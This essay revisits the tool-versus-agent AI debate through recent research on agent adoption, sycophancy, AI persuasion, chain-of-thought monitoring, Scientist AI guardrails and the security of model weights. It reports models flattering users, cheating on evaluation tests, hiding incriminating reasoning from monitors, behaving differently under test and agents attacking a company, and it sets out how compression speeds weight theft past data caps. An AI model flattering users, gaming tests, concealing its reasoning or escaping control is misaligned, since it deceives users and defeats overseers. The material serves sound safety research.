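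This doesn't support Karnofsky's forecast. He expected people to hold back from building machines that act because such machines were dangerous. Newport describes companies that built agents, advertised them and found that they didn't work very well. Nothing in his account suggests that the companies would hold back from building better ones.

### What Karnofsky got right and wrong

Karnofsky was right that the execute instruction is separable. In an agent built on a language model, it is in a separate program from the model, and anyone can delete it. He was also right that tools would come before agents, since ChatGPT was released more than two years before agents were useful to most programmers. The institute's supporters had resisted these two claims more than the rest of his case because they expected intelligence and agency to arrive together.

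He was wrong that people would leave the instruction out. In the 2012 thread, one commenter thought agents were inevitable because people had built the atomic bomb as soon as they knew how. Another replied that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had built a cobalt bomb. The first commenter conceded part of the point, but answered that a weapon able to destroy the whole planet would benefit no one, while AI promised great benefits. This was roughly right, though the benefits that persuaded people to build agents were small, everyday ones.

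Karnofsky had appealed to the conventional wisdom that one must be very sure of a computer before letting it act. People in fact apply a much looser rule. Let p be the chance that an agent succeeds, S the working time it saves if it does, C the time needed to instruct and check it, and L the loss from a failure. Delegating pays if

p × S > C + (1 − p) × L.

Suppose a programmer delegates a three-hour task with p at 46%, and spends 20 minutes instructing the agent and checking its work. If she can throw away a bad repair, L is close to zero, and she spends 20 minutes to save an average of 83. Delegation would still save time if the agent succeeded only one time in eight. If a failure would mean losing a week's work, as a botched contract might, the same agent isn't worth using.

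This explains why programmers adopted agents first. It also shows that the 2012 debate missed how small each decision would be. Karnofsky pictured someone deciding whether to unleash an AGI, with everything at stake at once, and reasonably expected most people to refuse. The actual decisions were about one repository or one spreadsheet, and each was sensible for the person who made it. But L counts only that person's losses, not harm to strangers such as the company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026.

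The record therefore supports Gwern's economic argument that people would choose agents because they want results and have limited attention. People chose agents while the agents still failed more often than not.

Gwern's other argument, that acting makes a system more intelligent, is harder to judge. He reasoned that human records leave out the mistakes experts avoid, so a model trained only on those records has gaps that practice would expose. Consistent with this, horizons grew faster as developers did more reinforcement learning. But METR's tasks mostly measure skill at acting, which practice should improve anyway, and his argument holds only if agents also give better answers.

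An experiment could settle whether training a model to act also makes it better at answering questions. Researchers would take two copies of one pretrained model and, using the same amount of computation for each, train one to predict more text and the other to carry out long tasks with real consequences. Then they would remove every scaffold and ask both copies questions far from anything in the tasks, such as questions about a drug trial or a disputed point of history. Experts would grade the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. If the copy trained on tasks did clearly better, and the gap widened with more computation, anyone who insisted on a pure tool would be accepting a worse adviser. If the two did equally well, a developer could keep the tool and lose only the convenience of having it act.

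## Is a machine that only answers safe?

A tool built without the execute step would still give people answers to act on. In the objection reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky expected that a tool would have no reason to mislead its user, would show its reasoning transparently, and would go wrong only by misunderstanding a question. Nobody could test these predictions on a general-purpose tool in 2012, but years of evidence from chat assistants now show that they have held up unevenly.

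### Pleasing the user

Developers train chat assistants partly on whether people like their answers, whereas nothing in Karnofsky's picture of Google Maps depends on whether the driver is pleased.

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave the company's early view of why the model had become sycophantic, or prone to telling users what they want to hear. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. The company believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

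Reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference of this kind into a strong habit. Developers usually include a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Under that penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of an agreeable reply over a frank one by

exp(d/β),

where d is the extra reward for agreeing and β is the strength of the penalty. If a model agreed 20% of the time at first and d is twice β, the odds rise about sevenfold and the model ends up agreeing 65% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces this path from people's comparisons of replies to a biased reward, and from there to the model's behaviour. It also proposes a change to training that would stop agreement from rising. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

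OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the users' approval. This was a poor check because the model had learned to win approval.

Sycophancy went well beyond one update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 Reddit forum posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by other readers, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

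In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering model or a franker one. Those who got the flattering model were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things than those who got the franker one. People also trusted flattering models more and were more willing to use them again. In a separate experiment, telling participants whether a reply came from an AI or a person did not significantly change its effect on their judgment.

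Newer models seem to be less sycophantic. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) tested 60 models in short scenes in which a user keeps pushing for four turns. One user insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and grows contemptuous. Another plans to quit work tomorrow to become a day trader and asks the model to believe in the plan. Models that scored higher on a public capability index gave way less often, with a rank correlation of −0.64 to −0.69 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). In a second set of scenes, Anthropic's models gave way in 7% of conversations, OpenAI's in 38% and Meta's in 58%. Parikh chose those scenes because models differed on them, so the rates don't show how often models give way in ordinary use. The trend with capability goes against earlier reports that sycophancy grows with a model's size.

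Flattery therefore looks like a fault that developers can reduce if they try, but it still contradicts what Karnofsky promised. He was right that a tool needn't want anything, but he inferred that it wouldn't mislead people. A model can do so without wanting anything if its training rewarded replies that people liked.

### Changing people's minds

Even if a tool has no motive of its own, its owner can tell it to persuade people. In the preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well that works in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. To isolate the effect of persuasion, the researchers compared the changes in rating with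 those of people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political.

The AI moved opinions by about 13 points, and no group of people matched it.

| Human persuaders | Their average effect | The AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
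| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had picked the topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win £1,000. Forty-three of them then got another eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but they still finished four points behind.

The AI's advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

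In the fourth experiment, the persuaders asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21p over the control group, and the canvassers by 7p, although their firm had spent seven years fundraising for the same charity.

Five to ten months later, the shift in opinion caused by the AI had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift caused by the human persuaders was too small to detect. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked for about 14 minutes, which few people would do with a stranger's chatbot. A single chat is unlikely to change anyone's politics permanently, but many people now talk to an assistant every day.

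The AI did all this in tool mode, by writing text and leaving people to decide. The researchers had told it to persuade, so the experiments are no evidence that an assistant would do so unprompted. But Karnofsky's proposal relies on a person judging the advice before acting on it, and that judgment turns out to be fairly easy to sway. The risk is greatest where the tool's owner means to mislead, a danger Karnofsky and Tallinn had both accepted.

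### Reading the reasoning

Many current models produce something that looks like the list of scored options Karnofsky wanted. Since late 2024, developers have trained them to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each word a model writes becomes part of its input for the next, so the chain of thought stores intermediate results, which people can also read.

The scores displayed in Karnofsky's scheme are the same numbers that produced the ranking. A chain of thought, by contrast, is more text generated by the network, and it may leave out whatever determined the answer.

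To test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers slip a hint into a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier tests in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then tested 12 models with publicly available weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. For hints about the user's opinion, the average was 53.9%. These figures are rough because three ways of classifying the same answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

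A keyword search found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it, but the answers are also shorter, which leaves less room to mention it. Either way, a user who reads only the answer learns less about how the model reached it.

An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful for safety. A model that has to plan something long and complicated may need to write the plan down, and an overseer can then find it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) relays OpenAI's claim that its chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running, would probably have caught its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

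The newest models are harder to monitor by reading their chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information there. Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to. The company stressed that these were artificial tests, that it had found no sign of coded reasoning, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. It still took the trend seriously and wanted auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

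Davies and Bearman list five conditions for relying on a chain of thought:

1. The model has to write one, and has to need it for difficult problems.
2. People can read it.
3. It matches the calculation that the model actually performed.
4. A monitor that reads it catches harmful behaviour.
5. Reading it catches more than watching the model's actions alone.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all reported that their models are getting harder to monitor, and none of them publishes a measure for every condition. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, though it still found the model's reasoning legible.

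The first condition depends on the model's design. According to press reports, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed, Astra uses a "looped" network that passes its calculations through the same layers repeatedly. Such a network can do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

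People can therefore see more of a model's reasoning than they could when ChatGPT came out, though much less than Karnofsky promised. They may end up seeing less of it if unreadable reasoning proves faster or more capable.

### Common sense and the cauldron

Karnofsky expected a tool's misreadings to be innocent mistakes, while MIRI thought that an AI's misreadings could be disastrous. In MIRI's cauldron story, the machine scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not, so its expected score is

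EU = 1 × P(full) + 0 × P(not full) = P(full).

Adding another bucket always makes it slightly more likely that the cauldron is full, so the machine keeps pouring and floods the room. It also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't add water when it is off.

A commenter on *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* argued that if the story were basically right, GPT-4 should already have made many silly mistakes by taking instructions too literally, but it mostly hadn't. Another commenter explained this by saying that "fill the cauldron" only asks for a cauldron that is full enough, and that a model learns this along with the words when it learns to imitate human writing. The same commenter thought the training that teaches models to refuse dangerous requests was rather imperfect. Someone else replied that none of this would matter if a developer trained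 a machine to pursue one simple goal desperately.

On everyday requests, the evidence supports Karnofsky against MIRI. But he was wrong that a tool would err only by misreading requests. A sycophantic assistant hasn't misread the question, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tests was hardly a failure of comprehension. Better understanding of language doesn't fix these errors and may make them harder to notice.

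### Answers nobody can check

The cancer cure in Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* was an answer that people would have to take on faith. Mathematics offers the best case for avoiding this.

Expert referees can take months to check a difficult proof, so people could not keep up with an AI that produced hundreds of them. But an AI can also write its proofs in Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. The checking program is fairly small, and it accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules, regardless of who or what wrote it.

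Once a proof checker such as Lean has verified a proof, people can accept the theorem without understanding the argument or trusting the machine that wrote it. They still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it does. Lean's main library, for example, defines 1/0 as 0 so that every division has a result, and a carelessly stated theorem about 1/x could be true only because of that definition. But a mathematician can usually read a statement far more quickly than its proof.

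This works much less well outside mathematics and software. A computer can check that a drug will work if certain assumptions about a protein are true, but somebody has to test those assumptions in a laboratory. For advice about a marriage or a war, there is usually no agreed statement to prove.

### Scientist AI

If assistants mislead people because developers train them to please, developers could instead train a system for accuracy alone. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argued for this approach with colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would explain the world and answer questions about it without having goals of its own. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to develop it.

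One part of the system would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions. It would not settle on one theory. The probability that a statement A is true, given the data D, would be

P(A | D) = Σ P(A | T) × P(T | D),

where the sum runs over the theories T, P(T | D) is the probability of a theory given the data, and P(A | T) is the probability of A if that theory is right. Suppose a doctor asks whether a new drug will damage a patient's liver. One theory, with a probability of 70%, puts the risk at 1%. Its only rival, with a probability of 30%, puts it at 20%. The system would answer

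0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%.

A system that relied on the likelier theory would have answered 1%.

This calculation does not depend on who is asking or what they hope to hear. The design also separates whether somebody wrote a sentence from whether the sentence is true. A language model trained to predict text will continue a con man's letter in his style, whereas a Scientist AI would estimate the probability that his claims were true.

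There are far too many theories to do the calculation exactly, so a neural network has to approximate it. The network might have goals even though the exact calculation has none. Tallinn had the same worry about Karnofsky's prediction function, and the formula can't settle the question there either.

Predictions can also affect what they predict. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* noted that the programmers of Karnofsky's tool would have to decide whether it predicted what happens if people take an action or what happens if the tool recommends that action. A system that learns from the accuracy of its published forecasts could learn to make self-fulfilling ones. Its designers might avoid this by training it only on outcomes that its forecasts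 could not have influenced.

### A guardrail for agents

The formula doesn't prevent anyone from running a Scientist AI in a loop that carries out its answers, as developers have done with chat assistants.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* partly allows for this by proposing that Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail on agents that people build despite the danger. In the simplest version, the guardrail estimates the probability of harm before an agent carries out an action a, and lets it proceed only if

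P(harm | a, D) < ε,

where ε is a limit that people have chosen. With ε at 5%, the guardrail would stop an agent from prescribing the liver drug, even though the likelier theory makes the drug look safe.

This is a better answer than Karnofsky had, because it doesn't require everyone to give up agents, but developers must still install the guardrail and someone must define harm. An agent that deletes a customer's files is bad for business, so developers have some reason to want a guardrail, but they will be less keen if it slows the agent down or blocks a lot of useful work. The 2025 paper offers a design and an argument for it, but no finished system. In late 2026 the leading companies were still building general-purpose agents, and OpenAI's main protection against misbehaviour by Astra, apart from training, was to monitor its use of software tools.

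Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI" needs a test result that a good chat assistant could not match. Researchers could ask both systems several thousand questions whose answers become known only after training, varying who asks and what that person hopes to hear. About 90% of the statements that the Scientist AI rates as 90% likely should turn out to be true, and its ratings should not change with the asker's hopes. When used as a guardrail for an AI agent, it should block harmful actions that a monitor reading the agent's chain of thought would miss, while allowing nearly all useful work. The agent must also be unable to tell the trial from ordinary use, since some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

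Researchers would then need to repeat the trial with larger and more capable versions. If those versions were accurate except on questions where their answers influence what people do, that would be strong evidence that training on accuracy had given them something like a motive.

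## Can a model's weights be kept from thieves?

A guardrail like the one Bengio proposed would run on the developer's computers, as does a monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought. Anyone who copies the model's weights can run the model without either safeguard and retrain it, and the developer can't switch off the copy or take it back. Much of the security work on AI risk therefore came to centre on protecting the weights.

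In 2012 Szabo wanted every computer to resist every hostile program. Guarding one file of model weights is a far smaller job, but it has still proved very hard.

### Why thieves want the weights

The standard reference is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation. Training a leading model requires spending on data, research and many chips, and the weights contain the result. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. RAND put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, so a thief who spent another $78 million running a stolen copy could generate more than 15 trillion tokens.

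The weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can remember the plan of the network, called its architecture, and many engineers need to know it. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so moving them is slow and creates traffic that a defender might notice. Hardly anyone needs to read them in full, because a researcher can send a request to a program that uses the weights and returns only the model's answer.

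RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 methods of attack in nine categories. Attackers can exploit flaws in software, steal passwords, undermine the system that controls access, or find a less protected copy of the weights outside it. They can also attack the AI software itself, eavesdrop on equipment, break into the building, go through a supplier, or bribe or blackmail staff. Attackers had already used nearly all of these methods against one organisation or another.

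The experts then judged how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. Eight methods were probably beyond amateurs, criminal gangs and company insiders but within reach of states. RAND defined a security level for each class.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multi-factor login, access logs, the ordinary security of a cloud provider |
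| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and company insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies, which can mount over 100 a year | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
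| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Suppose an attacker has a 70% chance of getting through any one layer. The chance of getting through two is 49%, through four 24%, and through eight about 6%. Multiplying probabilities this way helps the defender, though it hurts programmers who try to catch every bug. The calculation holds only if the layers fail independently. If one administrator's password opens all eight, they amount to one layer, and an attacker who finds a forgotten backup on an ordinary server bypasses them all.

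RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought that SL3 would stop everybody, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others found that limit unnecessary or unworkable. The number might matter because anyone with access could give in to a bribe or a threat. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so per year, a company that gives access to 1,000 people has a 63% chance of at least one such case in a year. With 30 people, the chance is 3%.

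For SL5, RAND's conclusion was blunt: "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible."

### A draft for the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to make it possible to keep a model's weights from thieves. Its members include engineers, security staff from AI companies and former government officials. The group published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026.

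The assumed attacker is equivalent to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, and can use access that their state has built up over decades. The assumed defender is mainly a company whose AI can almost do AI research by itself. Such a model would be worth more to the company as a researcher than as a product, so the company could accept disconnecting it from the internet.

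The draft's isolated network may link several sites but has no connection to the outside. Within it, the computers that work directly with the weights are kept in "weight enclaves", each of which must fit in a single facility. Staff may run a program in an enclave only after testing it and adding a cryptographic signature that would reveal any later change, and nobody may try out code there interactively. Experiments designed by the AI run elsewhere on the isolated network, in a confined environment with few privileges.

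Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps the amount of data that can leave. Staff have to carry anything larger out on encrypted disks. The cap is meant to work even if every other defence has failed unnoticed. However, companies often want to train one model in several data centres at once, which requires constant heavy traffic between them, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may be infeasible under their rules.

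Encrypted weights are still exposed while a chip is computing with them. The draft therefore calls for accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, with protections of their own:

1. Before the accelerator decrypts anything, it locks the surrounding computer out of its memory.
2. It runs only authorised, signed code.
3. It encrypts the results before letting the computer see its memory again.
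4. It encrypts everything that it sends to other accelerators, after checking their identity.

This is a demanding form of confidential computing, the use of hardware to keep data secret even from the machine processing it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though it was not ready for everyday use in 2024. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on the surrounding computer's processor to isolate their memory, and makers of commercial chips did not promise protection against physical attack. New security features take years to design into a chip, so companies have to ask for them long before they need them.

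The draft also sorts staff into five tiers of trust, with deeper checks and closer monitoring at each higher tier. Only people in the highest tier may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Visitors pass through a pair of interlocking doors into rooms with no wireless devices and, wherever safety rules allow, no windows. But a company has fewer ways to investigate its employees than a government does, and Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether private vetting can ever be good enough against this attacker.

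They aim for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. That may be too late. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated AI researchers by 2028, so if both schedules hold, those models could exist before companies can protect their weights at SL5.

The standard also covers a misaligned AI inside the enclave that sabotages research or tries to copy itself out. Thiergart and colleagues leave specific measures against this to later versions, because the defences against states and against such an AI overlap a good deal. The data cap works against both, since it limits any sender equally, but guards and interlocking doors do much less against an AI. An isolated network keeps strangers out, but the model is already inside, and its work has to leave the enclave to be useful.

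### Counting the days

How long the data cap delays a thief is a matter of division. If the weights take up M gigabytes, the cap lets out B gigabytes a day, and the thief can compress the weights by a factor of c, then copying them takes

T = M / (c × B) days.

A thief would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to copy two terabytes of weights if outgoing data were capped at 1 gigabyte a day. Compressing the weights tenfold first would cut the time to 200 days.

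In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) studied how much a thief could compress a model's weights. Developers need a compressed model to run well immediately, but a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with further training. This costs far less than training a model from scratch. Using this method, the researchers compressed a small model about sixteenfold, and it lost only 1.6% on a standard test of knowledge. They suspect that larger models could be compressed a hundredfold or more, but they have not shown this for a leading model.

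Delay gives the defender time to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues assume the same chance p of detection each day, so a theft lasting T days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. The table uses p = 0.5%.

| Compression | Days to copy 2 terabytes at 1 gigabyte a day | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 0.004% |
| Tenfold | 200 | 37% |
| Hundredfold | 20 | 90% |

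A cap that seems safe to the defender could therefore offer almost no protection. If a thief can compress the weights a hundredfold, making the theft take 2,000 days requires a cap of 10 megabytes a day, or somewhat under two million words of plain text. That might be enough for a research group. The draft suggests ways to save space, such as deleting the model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave.

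A popular chat assistant could not operate under an output limit tight enough to protect its weights. Brown and colleagues estimate that a typical user who only reads text receives about ten pages a day, or around 30 kilobytes. For 100 million users that comes to 3 terabytes a day, more than the size of the weights. Some of RAND's experts called output limits extremely useful, while others called them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. The arithmetic suggests that the supporters are right about a model kept for internal research and the sceptics are right about a mass product.

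### What developers have promised

Anthropic has published the most detailed commitments. It based the first version of its safety policy, in September 2023, on if-then promises. If a model passed a certain level of dangerous ability, the company would add stricter safeguards, including some against theft of the model's weights. If it could not add them in time, it would pause.

In May 2025 Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect, a set of protections for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Shortly before, it had changed which attackers ASL-3's security measures had to stop. According to Anthropic's record of changes, the earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text also excluded employees who could request access to the systems that process the weights.

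Critics objected that the insiders excluded from the standard might include a large part of the technical staff. Excluding them also weakens the defence against outsiders, since a hacker who takes over an employee's laptop gets whatever access the employee has. On RAND's scale, SL3 includes protection against insiders, so a standard that leaves many of them out falls short of that level.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise to pause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company reasoned that some of the old commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because a company that keeps them alone may fall behind. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists what the company will do by itself in one column and what the whole industry ought to do in another. For AI that can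 automate research, the industry column recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic does not promise SL4 in its own column, but it does promise to fund "moonshot" research into security against the best-resourced attackers and to keep logs of all critical development work.

Other companies had committed to less. In 2025 Google DeepMind only recommended that the industry adopt security at around SL4 for AI that had largely replaced human researchers. OpenAI listed sensible practices in its policy but did not specify which attackers they should stop.

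The argument about falling behind is weaker for security than for most safeguards, because a theft also costs a company its lead. Suppose a company is L months ahead of its rivals, strong security would delay it by s months, and without that security there is a chance q that a rival steals the weights and catches up at once. If the security works, it preserves more of the lead on average whenever

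s < q × L.

A company with a six-month lead and an even chance of theft should accept a delay of up to three months to secure its weights, but only two weeks if its lead is one month. A close race therefore discourages security even in a company that takes theft seriously, which supports Anthropic's case for rules that bind everyone.

### What thieves have taken so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier reported that one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked irretrievably. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA online after the company had shared it with selected researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had also leaked. In both cases the developer had given the weights to outsiders and one of them passed them on,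 so the leaks don't contradict the 2026 report's finding about theft.

The clean record is weaker evidence than it seems, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never find out. RAND reported that the most skilled intruders usually go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the state operations they knew about had never become public. Companies that discover a theft may also prefer not to disclose it.

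The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that security varies widely between developers, and that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Developers could make some improvements quickly, but securing buildings and the supply of hardware would probably take years. Private companies lack governments' secret intelligence about attackers.

A different kind of break-in became public in April 2026. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it let only selected organisations test because it considered the model so capable at hacking. SiliconANGLE (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that a small group from a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg had seen screenshots and a live demonstration. According to Fortune (2026), one member of the group worked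 for an Anthropic contractor, and the group had guessed where to find the model from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, a start-up that helps to train AI. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside supplier's systems.

The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, and neither account mentions copied weights. Anthropic could still cut the group off because it was using the model on servers it did not control. If the group had taken the weights, Anthropic could not have stopped it from using them. But the intruders got in just the way RAND had warned about, through a contractor, a supplier and an earlier leak at a third company, without needing a sophisticated attack on Anthropic's own computers.

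### Is this Szabo's programme?

Szabo had argued that on secure enough computers an AI's intelligence and goals would not matter. Of the protections proposed for weights, the data cap comes closest to that ideal. Like a long cipher key, it limits a spy, a virus and a language model in the same way, and intelligence helps the sender only by improving compression.

Most of the other security measures, such as vetting staff, checking references and making people work in pairs, depend on judging people's intentions, which Szabo hoped to make unnecessary.

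The bigger difference is that Szabo wanted to protect people's property from software, whereas SL5 protects a company's model weights from theft. SL5 does not protect a shopkeeper when malware written by an AI empties his bank account. At best, it reduces the number of criminals who have such an AI.

A closer precedent is Karnofsky's wish for security against people reckless enough to launch unsafe agents. Keeping the weights from people who would run them without limits serves that purpose. RAND's acknowledgements thank Karnofsky, among others, for help with editing, reviewing and strategic thinking. Companies have partly adopted this idea. They have spent money and published policies, but none has built the defenses the specialists consider necessary against the strongest states.

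Researchers elsewhere in the field still share Szabo's aims. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 specialists which areas of AI security were most important. Rules that restrict what each AI agent may access ranked third. They resemble Szabo's plan to give every program only the powers it needs. Research into AI that writes more secure code ranked fifth, and formal verification, or proving mathematically that a system has certain security properties, ranked ninth. Confidential computing ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights ranked eighth.

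A national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first. Since this isn't a technical measure, its ranking suggests that the specialists don't expect technical defences to be enough. Some of the writers disclose that they work for companies that sell security tests, audits and monitoring, but only a government could supply a deterrence strategy.

### Ways around the vault

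Even perfect security at one company would protect only that company's weights. Many developers publish theirs for anyone to download. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best of these open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the gap at only several months. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, an open-weight model may therefore have a similar one in less than a year, even if the closed model's weights are never stolen.

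That time could still be valuable. If an AI can find flaws in widely used software, for example, a few months may be enough to repair the worst of them. Developers of open-weight models can also try to leave the dangerous ability out of the model. Removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against later tampering as defences added after training, although it may also remove useful knowledge. OpenAI used some of these methods in the open models it released in 2025, and reported that deliberately retrained versions did not reach its thresholds for high risk. Few other developers test a model against malicious retraining before releasing it, and nobody yet knows how to estimate how dangerous a determined user could make one.

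A rival can also copy a model without access to its weights through distillation, which means collecting many of the model's answers and training its own model to produce similar ones. A company that sells answers can limit how many each customer gets and watch for suspicious patterns, but it can't keep the answers secret. Brown and colleagues note that such copies usually perform much worse than the original, so distillation helps a rival catch up only part of the way, whereas stealing the weights would give it the full model.

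Know-how is even harder to contain than weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applied RAND's earlier method to the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. They found 44 methods of attack and defined five security levels to match. An insight might be a few lines of code that somebody can pass on in a short conversation or read off a colleague's screen, so capping outgoing data doesn't protect it.

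Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, in which each person learns only what the job requires and as few people as possible know the whole. At lower levels of security this is ordinary good practice. Defending against the strongest states could require isolated buildings and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Researchers who can't talk to one another make slower progress and are less likely to catch each other's mistakes. Both problems affect safety research as much as capability research.

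A thief who steals the know-how but not the weights still has to pay to train a model. That expense stops most criminals, but it would hardly stop a rich state or a large competitor.

### Who holds the keys?

The more serious objection is that if companies succeed in keeping their most capable models secret, a few people inside those companies will control something that nobody outside can inspect, copy or match. Under the SL5 draft, the company's own security chief certifies the facilities, a small group of trusted staff handles the weights, and the company may use the model to improve its own AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts the spread of power among the benefits of open-weight models. Open weights also let outsiders look for faults and let people in poorer countries adapt models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

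One reply is that theft is a poor way to share power, because people who can get past strong security mostly work for states or criminal syndicates and are unlikely to share what they take with the public. Another is that a company or government can publish secret weights later if they prove safe enough, but nobody can take back weights that have been published. RAND did not oppose open release and asked only that the decision depend on the risks of the particular model.

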